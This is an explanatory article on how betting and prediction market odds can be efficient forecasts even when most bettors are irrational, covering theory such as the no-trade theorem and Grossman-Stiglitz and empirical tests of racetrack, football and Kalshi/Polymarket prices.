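# How betting odds can be efficient when bettors are not rational

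## Betting markets, odds and the meaning of efficiency

In a betting market, people stake money on an uncertain event, such as a horse race, a football match or an election. The odds determine what each stake pays if it wins. They also serve as forecasts, because the payout on an outcome shrinks as more people come to think it likely. In 1949 the psychologist Richard Griffith compared the odds at American racetracks with the race results and found that the odds closely matched the horses' chances of winning. Researchers have since made similar comparisons for many sports and for politics. Yet most people who bet lose money, and many of them reason poorly about chance. Explaining how their bets can still produce good forecasts requires understanding how stakes are turned into odds and defining what makes a forecast good.

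### Three ways of making odds

A bettor is anyone who stakes money on an outcome, whether at a racetrack window or on a trading screen. The type of market determines what happens to the stake.

In parimutuel betting, the system used at American racetracks, all stakes go into one pool, the operator keeps a percentage and the winners share the rest. In *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, a set of lecture notes from University College Dublin, Whelan (2026) gives the example of a $1,000 pool from which the track takes 10%, leaving $900. Each dollar bet on the winning horse returns $2 if bettors put $450 on that horse, and $1.50 if they put $600 on it. The odds depend on how bettors divide their money, so nobody sets them, and they keep changing until betting closes. Bettors therefore never know exactly what odds they will get, although operators post provisional figures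 and often refresh them every 30 or 45 seconds.

A bookmaker quotes odds and takes the other side of each bet itself. Customers know their payout at the moment they bet, and the bookmaker carries the risk. In decimal form, odds of D return D for every unit staked, with the stake included. Whelan (2026), in *Basics of Betting Markets*, writes a bookmaker's odds as

D = (1 − m) / p

where p is the bookmaker's estimate of the chance that the bet wins and m is the margin, the share of stakes the bookmaker expects to keep. A bookmaker who gives a team a 50% chance and wants a 5% margin offers 1.90 instead of the fair 2.00. The estimate itself comes from models and from watching who bets on what.

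A betting exchange matches customers who want to bet against each other and charges a commission on winnings, without betting itself. To "back" an outcome is to bet that it will happen, and to "lay" it is to bet that it will not. A few hours before England played Serbia in November 2025, customers on the exchange Betfair were offering to accept €15,759 of bets on England at odds of 1.29. Others were waiting to back England with €20,472 at the slightly better odds of 1.30. Whelan (2026) calculates in *Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets* that the exchange's margin on the match was about 1.6% after commission, compared with 4.7% to 8.5% at the bookmakers.

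A prediction market usually works like an exchange but quotes prices instead of odds. Its basic contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, and trades at between 1 and 99 cents. A buyer at 5 cents risks 5 cents to win 95, and the seller risks 95 to win 5. Since the contract pays out, on average, one cent for each percentage point of the event's chance, its price can be read as a probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, say this reading holds if bettors are risk neutral, meaning they care about the average payout and not about how widely payouts vary. They think this assumption is reasonable for the small sums people usually stake.

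### From odds to probabilities

A bookmaker might price the favourite in a tennis match at 1.80 and the underdog at 2.10. (A British bookmaker would write 4/5 and 11/10, an American one −125 and +110.) Someone who keeps backing players at 1.80 breaks even by winning 1/1.80, or 55.6%, of the time. At 2.10 the break-even rate is 1/2.10, or 47.6%.

These two figures cannot both be probabilities, because they sum to 103.2%. Bookmakers call that sum the overround, and the excess over 100% comes from the margin. (The margin is not quite 3.2%. It is 1 − 1/1.032, or 3.1%, and the two numbers drift apart as margins grow.) Dividing each break-even rate by the overround gives 53.8% for the favourite and 46.2% for the underdog, which do sum to 100%. These are the implied probabilities. For an event with any number of outcomes the rule is

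implied probability of outcome i = (1/Dᵢ) / (1/D₁ + 1/D₂ + … + 1/Dₙ)

In a parimutuel pool, the formula reduces to the horse's share of the money bet. A horse with $450 of a $1,000 pool bet on it has an implied probability of 45%, whatever percentage the track keeps.

The rescaling assumes that the margin affects every outcome equally, which is often untrue. In many markets, bets on unlikely outcomes lose more on average than bets on likely ones, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. Whelan warns that in these markets the rescaled figures overstate the longshot's chance and understate the favourite's. An implied probability is computed from the odds, so evidence is needed to show whether it equals the true chance.

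### Weak and strong efficiency

Financial economists usually follow Eugene Fama (1970) in defining an efficient market as one whose prices "fully reflect" available information. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, describe how competition brings this about. When information suggests that an asset will be worth more than its current price, traders compete to buy it until the price catches up.

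Wolfers and Zitzewitz give a 2003 example of this process in a betting market. An exchange listed a contract on whether John Poindexter, a Pentagon research official at the centre of a political row, would leave his job by the end of August. Early prices implied a 40% chance. On 31 July reports began to cite insiders who expected him to resign, and within minutes the price rose to around 80%, hours before the news was widely known. It fell back towards 50% as August passed without a departure date, then closed at 96% on the day he named one.

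Fama thought "fully reflect" was too general to test as it stood. *Anomalies* (Thaler and Ziemba, 1988) gives two more precise conditions for betting markets. A market is weakly efficient if no bet has a positive expected return, and strongly efficient if all bets have the same expected return. When the margin is positive, that common return is negative, so a strongly efficient market is also weakly efficient.

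The expected payout on a one-unit bet is the true chance of winning multiplied by the decimal odds, so the tennis match can illustrate both conditions:

| True chance of the favourite | Average payout at 1.80 (favourite) | Average payout at 2.10 (underdog) | Weakly efficient? | Strongly efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53.8% | 0.97 | 0.97 | yes | yes |
| 55% | 0.99 | 0.945 | yes | no |
| 60% | 1.08 | 0.84 | no | no |

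Strong efficiency holds only at 53.8%, while weak efficiency holds anywhere between 52.4% and 55.6%. The width of that band, 3.2 percentage points, equals the excess in the overround, so weak efficiency is a very loose condition where margins are large. Potters and Wit, in *Bets and Bids*, put the deductions at American racetracks at about 18% of stakes. In a two-horse race with that take, the band would be about 22 points wide, and the odds could be badly wrong without offering anyone a profitable bet. Unsurprisingly, then, Whelan (2026), in *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias*, reports that bookmakers' odds on football and tennis roughly meet the weak condition and fail the strong one.

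The word "expected" connects these conditions to Fama's phrase, because an expected return depends on what one knows. If the odds already reflect a piece of news, a bettor who has the news cannot use it to pick bets that do better than the rest. Odds are efficient when this is true of all the available information. Whether they are efficient therefore depends on which information counts as available. A trainer who alone knows that a horse is lame may have a profitable bet against it, even though the odds remain efficient with respect to everything the public knows.

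Weak efficiency is closer to the economist Michael Jensen's definition, which Vaughan Williams presents alongside Fama's in *Information Efficiency in Financial and Betting Markets*. Jensen calls a market efficient if nobody can make an economic profit by trading on a given set of information. Odds can meet this definition while leaving information out, as long as the missing information is worth less to a bettor than the margin costs.

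From here on, "weak" and "strong" efficiency have Thaler and Ziemba's meaning, which concerns the returns on bets. Fama used the same words differently, to classify markets by the information their prices reflect: past prices only (weak), everything public (semi-strong), or private knowledge as well (strong).

### Why bets suit the test

A company share has no final date on which its value is settled. Its price depends on profits far in the future and on what other people will later pay for it, so a researcher who suspects that the price is wrong can never compare it with the right one. In contrast, a one-unit bet on a tennis match at odds of 1.80 returns either 1.80 or nothing as soon as the match ends. Thaler and Ziemba add that bettors get quick, repeated feedback, which usually helps people learn. Betting markets therefore arguably have a better chance of being efficient than stock markets.

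Betting markets also make it easier to separate mispricing from a reward for risk, an advantage that *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting* (Moskowitz, 2021) exploits. When one group of shares earns more than another, the first group may have been too cheap, or its owners may have been rewarded for bearing a risk that investors dislike, such as heavy losses in a recession. Any test of whether share prices are efficient is therefore also a test of some theory about how investors price risk, which economists call the joint hypothesis problem. The score of a basketball game does not depend on the state of the economy or, fixed matches aside, on how people bet. If bets on one kind of team keep paying better than bets on another, a reward for economy-wide risk cannot be the reason.

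Bettors' tastes can still affect the odds. The economist Richard Quandt argued in 1986 that bettors who enjoy risk will accept a worse average return on a longshot for the chance of a large win. Unequal returns therefore mean that the odds are not strongly efficient, but bettors may still have judged the chances correctly.

A single result is very weak evidence of whether the odds were accurate, since a player with a 54% chance of winning still loses 46 matches in 100 on average. Researchers therefore judge odds over many events, often using calibration and the Brier score. Odds are well calibrated if events given a probability of p per cent happen about p per cent of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70%, for example, scores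 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Good calibration is not enough for efficiency, because a forecast can be calibrated while ignoring useful information. Someone who gave every runner in every ten-horse race a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but a bookmaker who set odds that way would soon lose a lot of money to bettors who looked at the horses' past results.

### Rational people and efficient prices

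A bettor is rational if they use their information correctly to form beliefs, and bet only when those beliefs and their aims justify it. In the tennis match, a rational bettor who wants to make money backs the favourite only if they believe its chance of winning exceeds 55.6%, and backs the underdog only if they believe the favourite's chance is below 52.4%. If their estimate falls between those figures, they don't bet. Someone who enjoys a match more with money on it may rationally pay the 3% margin for that enjoyment. Rational bettors can also be wrong if their information is poor. Bettors are irrational when they mishandle the information they have, including the odds, which reflect some of what other people know.

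Errors of this kind are noise if they have no common direction across bettors. Suppose a horse has a 20% chance of winning. One bettor, impressed by its last race, estimates 25%, and another, who remembers a bad race before that, estimates 15%. If most bettors instead treat a 2% chance as 5%, because people tend to give small probabilities too much weight, they share a bias, and adding more such bettors does not reduce it.

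Efficiency is a property of prices and rationality a property of people, so either can exist without the other. Rubinstein (2001) drew this distinction for finance in *Rational Markets*. He called a market "maximally rational" if every investor in it is rational, an assumption he thought no financial economist took seriously, and simply "rational" if its prices are what they would be if every investor were. He conceded that investors trade too much and diversify too little, but still defended the prices. The reverse can also happen. In a model that the economist Mukhtar Ali published in 1977, the typical bettor judges the chances correctly and everyone bets in their own interest as they see it, yet the parimutuel odds pay too much on favourites and too little on longshots for their chances. Accurate odds are therefore no proof that bettors are rational. The puzzle is how people who misjudge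 chances, bet for fun and mostly lose can together produce odds that few of them could have worked out alone.

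## Why rational bettors can be sufficient for efficient odds but are not necessary

Efficient odds are easiest to explain in a market with plenty of rational bettors. Suppose casual bettors at a racetrack have put $4,000 on horse A and $6,000 on horse B, but everything known about the race gives each horse a 50% chance. A's implied probability is only 40%. If the track keeps nothing, a dollar on A returns $2.50 when A wins, or $1.25 on average, so rational bettors who want to make money will back A. Each dollar they add shrinks the payout. Once they have added $2,000, the pool holds $6,000 on each horse, a dollar on A returns exactly a dollar on average, and they stop. If they overshoot, B becomes the profitable bet and attracts money. The implied probability settles at 50%, regardless of how the casual bettors chose their bets.

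This argument is sound, but it needs all of the following conditions:

- The bettors are rational and risk neutral, and they bet only for profit.
- They have the same information.
- They have enough money, and nothing limits their stakes.
- They can bet on every outcome.
- They know what a winning bet will pay, and can keep betting until the odds stop moving.
- They compete, so nobody holds back to protect the payout on their own earlier bets.
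- The operator charges no margin.

If we relax the last condition and let the track keep 18%, A is worth betting on only while its implied probability is below 41%, which is 82% of its true chance of 50%. The rational bettors therefore stop after putting in about $170. The odds are then weakly efficient, but A's implied probability is still nine percentage points too low.

Without competition, the correction also stops early, as Rufus Isaacs pointed out in 1953. A lone informed bettor at a track with no takeout would earn nothing on average by betting the full $2,000, because the last dollars lower the payout on the first ones. The most profitable stake is about $900, which earns an average profit of about $100 and leaves A's implied probability at 45%.

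The share of rational bettors needed for efficient odds depends on the favourite's chance of winning. Potters and Wit consider a two-horse race in which each person bets one dollar and most people trust their own estimate of the chances, without revising it in response to the odds. These estimates are right on average, so if the odds were correct, half of these naive bettors would think the odds understated the favourite's chance and half would think they overstated it. Their money would therefore split evenly between the horses. If a fraction f of all bettors are rational and all back the favourite, they can raise its share of the pool to at most f + (1 − f)/2. That share can reach the favourite's true chance W only if f is at least 2(W − ½). One bettor in five has to be rational if the favourite has a 60% chance, and four in five if it has a 90% chance.

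### Rational bettors who cannot see the final odds

Racetrack bettors do not know what a winning bet will pay, and they rarely all have the same information. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2010), in *Noise, Information, and the Favorite-Longshot Bias in Parimutuel Predictions*, show that these two facts can make odds inefficient even if every bettor is rational. In their model, bettors start with the same beliefs about the horses. Each then receives a private signal, and all decide simultaneously whether to bet a dollar and on which horse. They are risk neutral and correctly anticipate how the others will respond to their signals. If bettors initially consider the horses equally likely to win and everyone bets, each does best to bet on the horse that they think is most likely to win after receiving their signal.

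A simplified case has two horses and ten bettors, each with an independent signal that is right 60% of the time. Seven signals favour A, so seven of the ten dollars go on A and its implied probability is 70%. But an outsider who saw the bets could use Bayes' rule, which compares how likely this split would be if A were going to win with how likely it would be if B were:

chance of A = (0.6⁷ × 0.4³) / (0.6⁷ × 0.4³ + 0.4⁷ × 0.6³) ≈ 84%

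The three signals for B cancel three of those for A, which leaves four for A. Each of the four multiplies the odds in A's favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Since 1.5⁴ is about 5, A is roughly five times as likely to win as B.

The evidence depends on the difference between the number of bets on A and on B, while the implied probability depends on their proportion. The two can diverge in either direction:

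| Bettors | Bets on A | Implied probability of A | Chance of A by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 84% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% | over 99.99% |

The odds exaggerate what the signals show when there are very few bettors and understate it when there are many. The understatement is one of several explanations for the favourite-longshot bias. The last row is extreme because it assumes that a hundred people have entirely independent signals. At a real track, many of them would have read the same newspaper, and some of what decides a race is unknowable beforehand.

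If the track keeps 18% in the ten-bettor race, a dollar on A returns 98 cents on average and a dollar on B returns 45 cents. The odds are weakly efficient but far from strongly efficient, even though no bettor made a mistake. Each bettor knew that the final odds would contain useful information but could not act on it. In a shorter paper, *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* (2008), Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the mispricing would disappear if bettors could revise their bets after seeing the final odds.

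Betting earlier would not obviously solve the problem. Bettors with good information do better to wait, both to hide it and to learn from other people's bets, so they tend to bet at the same time, in the last seconds. Asch, Malkiel and Quandt found in 1982 that changes in the odds close to the start of a race help predict the result, as one would expect if late bettors know more.

### The no-trade theorem

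The ten bettors have no financial reason to bet. Someone whose signal favours A can expect a dollar on A to return an average of 99.99 cents before the takeout and about 82 cents after it. The signal is worth nothing because the other bettors have equally good ones, and if A wins, most of them will share the payout. Ottaviani and Sørensen get people to bet by assuming that they enjoy it. If the enjoyment is worth less to them than the takeout costs, nobody in the model bets.

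This is a case of a more general result from Milgrom and Stokey (1982). *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* considers traders who have already made every exchange that would benefit them all, including for purposes such as insurance, and who then receive private information. Suppose they agree on how to interpret evidence, and it is common knowledge that everyone finds a proposed trade acceptable, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The new information then gives them no reason to trade, because one person's willingness to take a bet is evidence that the person on the other side should refuse it.

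Their example can be recast as an even-money bet on a two-horse race. The evidence about the race takes one of five forms, and each bettor can only partly tell which:

| Evidence | How often it occurs | A's chance of winning | A's backer sees | B's backer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
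| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the evidence is 3. A's backer knows that it is 3 or 4, which gives A a two-thirds chance. B's backer knows that it is 2 or 3, which gives B a two-thirds chance. If they think no further, both are happy to bet.

But B's backer would refuse on seeing 1, when A is a strong favourite. So if A's backer sees "1 or 2" and the bet is accepted, the evidence must be 2, when A usually loses. A's backer should therefore refuse on seeing "1 or 2", and also on seeing 5. B's backer, on seeing "4 or 5", can then expect the bet to go ahead only if the evidence is 4, when B usually loses, and should refuse too. If A's backer sees "3 or 4", B's backer would refuse at 4, so the bet can happen only at 3, when the horses are level and neither backer can expect to gain. Even the slightest dislike of risk, or any margin, would then stop the bet.

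Few people at a racetrack reason like this, and there would be little betting if they did. The theorem also leaves open how information would reach prices if nobody traded on it. Milgrom and Stokey prove that there are prices which would reveal everyone's information without any trade. However, Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), an economics blog post, objects that Milgrom and Stokey avoid explaining how prices form by assuming that every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price. The objection is especially hard to answer in parimutuel betting, where there are no odds until someone bets.

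### The Grossman-Stiglitz paradox

The no-trade theorem takes information as given, but in practice somebody has to study the horses. Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) examines who would pay for that work. Suppose researching a race properly costs $500. If the odds already reflect everything the research would uncover, nobody can profit from spending the $500, so people stop doing research and the odds no longer reflect it. That can't last either, because the first person to do some research can then profit from it.

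Their way out is to suppose that something besides information also moves prices. In their model some traders pay a cost c to learn part of what determines an asset's value, and the rest try to infer it from the price. They can do so only imperfectly, because the supply of the asset varies at random and a high price may just mean that supply is short. As more traders pay for information, the price reveals more of it and the advantage of paying shrinks. The number of informed traders settles where paying and not paying are equally attractive. At that point

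(uncertainty about the asset for someone who sees only the price) / (uncertainty for someone who paid) = e^(2ac)

where uncertainty means the variance of the asset's return and a measures how much traders dislike risk. The price is perfectly informative only if information is free. Otherwise there is what Grossman and Stiglitz call "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", which is just large enough to pay for the research.

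The amount of noise does not appear in this formula. Extra noise makes it easier to profit from information, so more traders buy information, and in this model their trading exactly offsets the extra noise. This result depends on specific assumptions about preferences and probabilities, but it suggests that having many ill-informed bettors need not make the odds worse, since their money also attracts people who know more.

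*Optimal Betting and Efficiency in Parimutuel Betting Markets with Information Costs* (Terrell and Farmer, 1996) applies similar reasoning to racetracks. Bettors in the model can pay to learn the true probabilities, but the takeout makes them stop betting before all returns are equal, and longshots remain the worst bets. So neither paradox rules out odds that are close to the truth. In both, profit-seeking bettors need to bet against people who are mistaken or who bet for another reason, such as enjoyment.

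### Accurate odds from inaccurate bettors

Odds can also be efficient when nobody in the market is rational. Suppose two people each have $100 to bet on a race between two horses, A and B. Both have studied the same record, which gives A a 60% chance if read correctly. One gives too much weight to a bad race and puts A's chance at 40%, while the other gives too much weight to a good race and puts it at 80%. Each divides their $100 between the horses in proportion to their own beliefs. This is an example of Kelly betting, the strategy that maximises the expected growth rate of a bettor's money if the bettor's beliefs are right.

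| | Stake on A | Stake on B |
|---|---|---|
| Believes A has a 40% chance | $40 | $60 |
| Believes A has an 80% chance | $80 | $20 |
| Pool | $120 | $80 |

60% of the pool is bet on A, which matches A's true chance of winning. With no takeout, a dollar bet on either horse returns a dollar on average, so the odds are strongly efficient. Both bettors expect to make about $17, but on average they will break even.

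In 1970, Fama listed three conditions that would guarantee an efficient stock market: no trading costs, free information, and agreement about what the information implies. He pointed out that none of them was necessary. Disagreement among investors does not make the market inefficient unless some of them can consistently judge the information more accurately than the market price reflects it.

The example proves that rational bettors are unnecessary, but its numbers were chosen to produce efficient odds. If the pessimist had bet $300 instead of $100, 50% of the pool would have been on A. Real odds are often close to the true probabilities, so something more reliable than luck must make them accurate.

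### Five ways a market can offset errors

In *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, Fehr and Tyran (2005) list five reasons economists give for thinking markets can compensate for irrational participants, but doubt that any of them always works. All five concern markets where participants' own trades set the price. A bookmaker could also correct customers' mistakes when setting the odds.

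One reason bettors need not be rational is that their individual errors may cancel out in the aggregate, as they did in the race above. This works only if the errors are random, and Fehr and Tyran note that the errors psychologists have documented are mostly systematic.

People may also learn from experience. Fehr and Tyran accept that this sometimes happens, but cite experiments in which traders kept misusing evidence about probabilities despite practice in a market. A little learning may even make prices less accurate. Giachini, Mousavi and Ottaviani (2024), in *From zero-intelligence to Bayesian learning*, simulated a prediction market on an event with a fixed probability, and varied how many past outcomes the bettors used to update their beliefs. Prices were accurate when bettors used none of the past outcomes or all of them, but less accurate when they used only some, because bettors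 with short memories reacted to the last few results, which contained almost no information about the next one.

The rules of trading can also help make a market efficient. Gode and Sunder showed in 1993 that an auction can allocate goods efficiently even when simulated traders post random prices, under rules that bar them only from trades that lose money by their own valuation. Fehr and Tyran reply that people trading under similar rules in laboratories have pushed prices far above any value the asset could have.

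If rational bettors win money from irrational ones, they will have more to stake next time, and their opinions will have more influence on the odds. This selection may take a long time. If A wins the race above, the optimist will have two-thirds of the money. If the same two bettors then stake everything on an identical race, A's implied probability will be 67%, further from the truth than before. Fehr and Tyran add that irrational traders who take larger risks can earn higher average returns, and so may survive in the long run.

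The last route depends on the marginal traders, those who are only just willing to trade, because they set the price. People with wild opinions may already have bought or sold all they can, so the price can be right if the marginal traders are rational. Kluger and Wyatt (2003) tested how many rational traders this takes, using the Monty Hall puzzle, a game with three doors in which switching doubles the chance of a prize. Groups of six traded one asset that carried the right to switch and another that did not. If at least two of the six understood the puzzle, the prices typically came close to the correct ratio of two to one, but only a quarter of the groups had two such people. In another experiment that Fehr and Tyran describe, most traders overvalued an asset, the few who knew better could sell only the units they already owned, and the price stayed close to the mistaken value.

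Fehr and Tyran think the outcome depends largely on how rational people respond to other people's mistakes. In a betting pool, money wrongly placed on A makes B pay more, which gives rational bettors a reason to back B. A few rational bettors can then offset many irrational ones. A prediction market on a distant election also lets people sell before the result, so a rational bettor who knows that a contract is overpriced may still buy it, hoping that others will soon pay even more. Buying for this reason adds to the error.

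## How accurate the odds are, and how badly most bettors do

Researchers test odds against results in four main ways. The simplest is a calibration plot, which groups bets by implied probability and shows how often each group won. If the odds are well calibrated, the points lie close to a diagonal line. They won't lie exactly on it because of luck. For example, if 100 horses each have a 30% chance of winning, usually between 21 and 39 of them will win.

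Regression can also show whether other information would have improved on the odds. A third method is to search past results for betting rules that would have made money, such as backing every home team. These searches easily mislead, since someone who tries 20 worthless rules should expect one to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Finally, researchers can compare the Brier score of the odds with that of a rival forecast for the same events.

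A bend in the calibration plot may be enough to refute strong efficiency, but only a betting rule that makes money after the bookmaker's margin refutes weak efficiency. If a rival forecast has a reliably better Brier score than the odds, the odds are missing some information, though that information may not be worth enough to cover the margin.

### Racetrack tips, point spreads and football

Anyone can read newspaper tips before a race, so efficient odds should already reflect them. Figlewski (1979), in *Subjective Information and Market Efficiency in a Betting Market*, tested this with the picks of 14 tipsters for 189 races at Belmont Park in New York. The study used a multinomial logit model, which gives each horse a score and converts the scores into chances that sum to 100%. The tips contained a good deal of information when the scores depended on them alone, but added almost nothing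 when the scores also depended on the odds. People betting at the track seemed to take the tips fully into account, while people using New York's off-track betting system did not. The final odds were therefore close to efficient with respect to the tips, even though some of the money came from people who had not fully used them.

Many bets on American football concern the margin of victory. If the point spread on a team is 6, a bet on that team wins only if it wins by more than 6 points. Bettors usually risk $11 to win $10, so they break even by winning 11 bets in 21, or 52.4%. If spreads are efficient, the regression

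actual margin of victory = a + b × point spread

should give an a close to 0 and a b close to 1.

In *Testing Rationality in the Point Spread Betting Market*, Gandar, Zuber, O'Brien and colleagues (1988) ran statistical tests of this kind on six seasons of professional games and could not reject efficiency. They then tried mechanical betting rules, which did poorly, and rules that bet against the general public, some of which made a profit, for instance by betting against the public when its money seemed to have moved the spread during the week.

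These results are compatible, because football scores vary so much that a regression can miss errors large enough to exploit. In *On the Probability of Winning a Football Game*, Stern (1991) found that the difference between the margin of victory and the spread averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of about 14 points. Over a season of 224 games, the average difference therefore has a standard error of 0.9 points. A spread that is wrong by one point gives one side of the bet a 52.9% chance of winning, which is just enough for a profit, but one season of data could easily fail to reveal the error. It also takes a long record to distinguish a profitable betting rule from chance. A success rate of 52.4% is two standard errors above 50% only after about 1,760 bets, or nearly eight such seasons of betting on every game.

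European football offers bigger samples. Angelini and De Angelis (2019), in *Efficiency of Online Football Betting Markets*, examined 41 bookmakers' odds on 11 leagues over 11 years. They assumed a bettor who always took the best odds available, which is a demanding test for the bookmakers. Eight leagues were efficient, and the other three offered profitable bets.

The accuracy of odds also depends on the type of bet. Hegarty and Whelan (2025) compared two markets on the same matches in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*. Odds on a home win, a draw or an away win had a strong favourite-longshot bias. The Asian handicap market, which gives the weaker team a head start in goals much as a point spread does, produced efficient forecasts. Knowledge about the teams was presumably the same in both markets, so ignorance of football cannot easily explain the difference.

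Croxson and Reade (2014), in *Information and Efficiency*, tested how fast prices on the betting exchange Betfair absorb news by looking at goals scored just before half-time. Hardly any news arrives during the break, so if prices kept drifting then, it would show that bettors were slow to work out what the goal meant. Prices adjusted so quickly and fully after the goals that nobody could have profited from a drift.

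### A million resolved questions

Prediction markets now supply far larger samples. Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer, Ben-Shachar and Gilead (2026) compared 1,014,122 forecasts with what happened, in a study published in *PNAS*. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the forecasts came from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covered 12 subject areas over ten years, and were made from a few hours to several years ahead. Polymarket and Kalshi take real money, while Manifold uses play money and Metaculus awards points, so the study covers collective forecasting in general as well as betting.

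The forecasts were well calibrated overall, even a quarter of the way through a contract's life, when most of the relevant information was still to come. They became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because participants got better at separating the events that would happen from those that would not.

NEWSru.co.il reports, however, that the forecasts were too high on military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low on elections. Errors that lean the same way over many questions suggest a shared bias, not just noise. Good calibration in the full sample can also partly result from opposite errors in different subjects cancelling out, so it doesn't show that forecasts about a particular subject, such as war, are accurate.

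Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examines such differences using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le fits a curve that converts the price p of a contract into the chance P that it pays out:

P / (1 − P) = A × [p / (1 − p)]ᵇ

If prices are perfectly calibrated, A and b both equal 1. An A above 1 means events happen more often than the prices imply. A b above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, so favourites are too cheap and longshots too expensive. A b below 1 means prices are too extreme. For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a month before they closed, b was 1.83. If A is 1, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a chance of about 83%, and a price of 30 cents to about 17%.

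The table gives Le's values of b on Kalshi at three points before the close. The last column is the average gap between prices and how often contracts at those prices paid out, weighted by the number of contracts traded.

| Subject | b, last hour | b, 1 to 2 days before | b, over a month before | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.73 | 11.7 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 2.2 |
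| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.20 | 1.6 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.37 | 1.6 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.74 | 0.8 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.36 | 0.7 |

Politics is the exception. Political prices were too close to 50 cents on Polymarket as well, with an average b of 1.45, compared with 1.06 for both sports and cryptocurrency. Le also estimated the relationship without assuming a particular curve, to check that the formula had not produced the pattern. Kalshi contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather.

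Le finds that political prices are too close to the middle, which makes them too high for unlikely outcomes, whereas the *PNAS* study by Dickerson and colleagues finds that election forecasts are too low on average. Both can be true if the underpricing of favourites outweighs the overpricing of longshots, but neither finding replicates the other.

There is also less evidence than the number of trades suggests, because thousands of trades may concern a single contract, and many contracts may depend on one election night. Le's political data from Kalshi contain only about 850 separate events. Once Le allowed for these connections, the standard errors were about 50 times what they would be if every trade were independent, and roughly half of the variation in b across subjects, horizons and trade sizes was estimation noise. Political prices were still too close to 50% after this correction.

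In Kalshi's political markets, the prices of large trades were further from the true probabilities than the prices of small ones. The value of b was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. Economists usually expect the opposite, because someone with good information has a reason to bet more. The gap on Polymarket was smaller, and Le could not distinguish it from zero after allowing for correlation between trades in the same market.

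### Why calibration is not enough

Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, said of the million forecasts' calibration, "Can't beat that." Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, considers calibration a poor standard. Giving every team a 50% chance in a sport without draws is well calibrated but uninformative, as is giving every runner in a ten-horse race a 10% chance. A forecaster who is certain of every winner and wrong once in 100 matches is less well calibrated but far more useful.

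The Brier score rewards the second forecaster, and it can be split into parts that explain why:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the forecasts and how often events with those forecasts happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between how often events with the same forecast happened and how often all the events happened. Uncertainty depends only on the events. When half of them happen, as with teams winning matches, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

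| Forecast | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every team | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% for favourites, which win 80% of the time | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 70% for the same favourites | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 100% for a team that wins 99% of the time | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | 0.01 |

The forecaster in the third row underestimates every favourite's chance of winning by ten percentage points, but scores much better than the perfectly calibrated forecaster in the first row.

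For example, Le finds that Kalshi's political prices had the worst miscalibration of the six subjects, 0.024, but also the highest resolution, 0.147, and therefore the best Brier score, 0.119. Sports prices had almost no miscalibration, but their resolution was 0.063 and their Brier score, 0.185, was the worst of the six. Sports may be harder to predict than politics, even if sports bettors are just as skilful. Many elections have a clear favourite weeks ahead, whereas leagues try to keep their teams evenly matched, and no forecaster can predict the luck in a close game. We can judge how good the prices are only by comparing them with other forecasts of the same events.

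### Markets against other forecasters

One election cannot settle which of two forecasts was better, though people often base such comparisons on one. On the evening of 5 November 2024, for example, contracts on the US presidential election traded near 62 cents, while the polls had pointed to a close race. Company earnings provide more cases for comparison.

Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Prediction Markets*, studied 299 contracts that Polymarket offered between September and November 2025. Each paid $1 if a company's earnings per share exceeded the consensus, meaning the average analyst forecast when the contract opened. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction that the company would beat the consensus, the market was right 68% of the time a week before the announcement and 77% of the time the day before. The forecasts that analysts revised after the contracts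 opened were on the correct side of the original consensus only 62% of the time.

However, 74% of the companies beat the consensus. Always predicting a beat would have been more accurate than the market a week ahead and only three percentage points less accurate on the last day. Analysts have a reason to keep forecasts low, because managers like to report that they exceeded expectations. The market predicted a beat for 81% of the companies and the analysts for 56%, so the market's lead over the analysts may come largely from bettors knowing that companies usually beat the consensus.

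The prices still contained information beyond this general pattern. Gómez-Cram and colleagues tested how well earnings surprises explained share price moves when companies announced their earnings. Surprises measured against analysts' forecasts explained 3.6% of the variation, those measured against the market's forecasts explained 4.0%, and the two together explained 5.8%. Each set of forecasts therefore reflected something about investors' expectations that the other did not, which suggests that the contract prices did not already include everything in the analysts' forecasts. The market matched the professionals even though an average of only $23,000 changed hands per contract.

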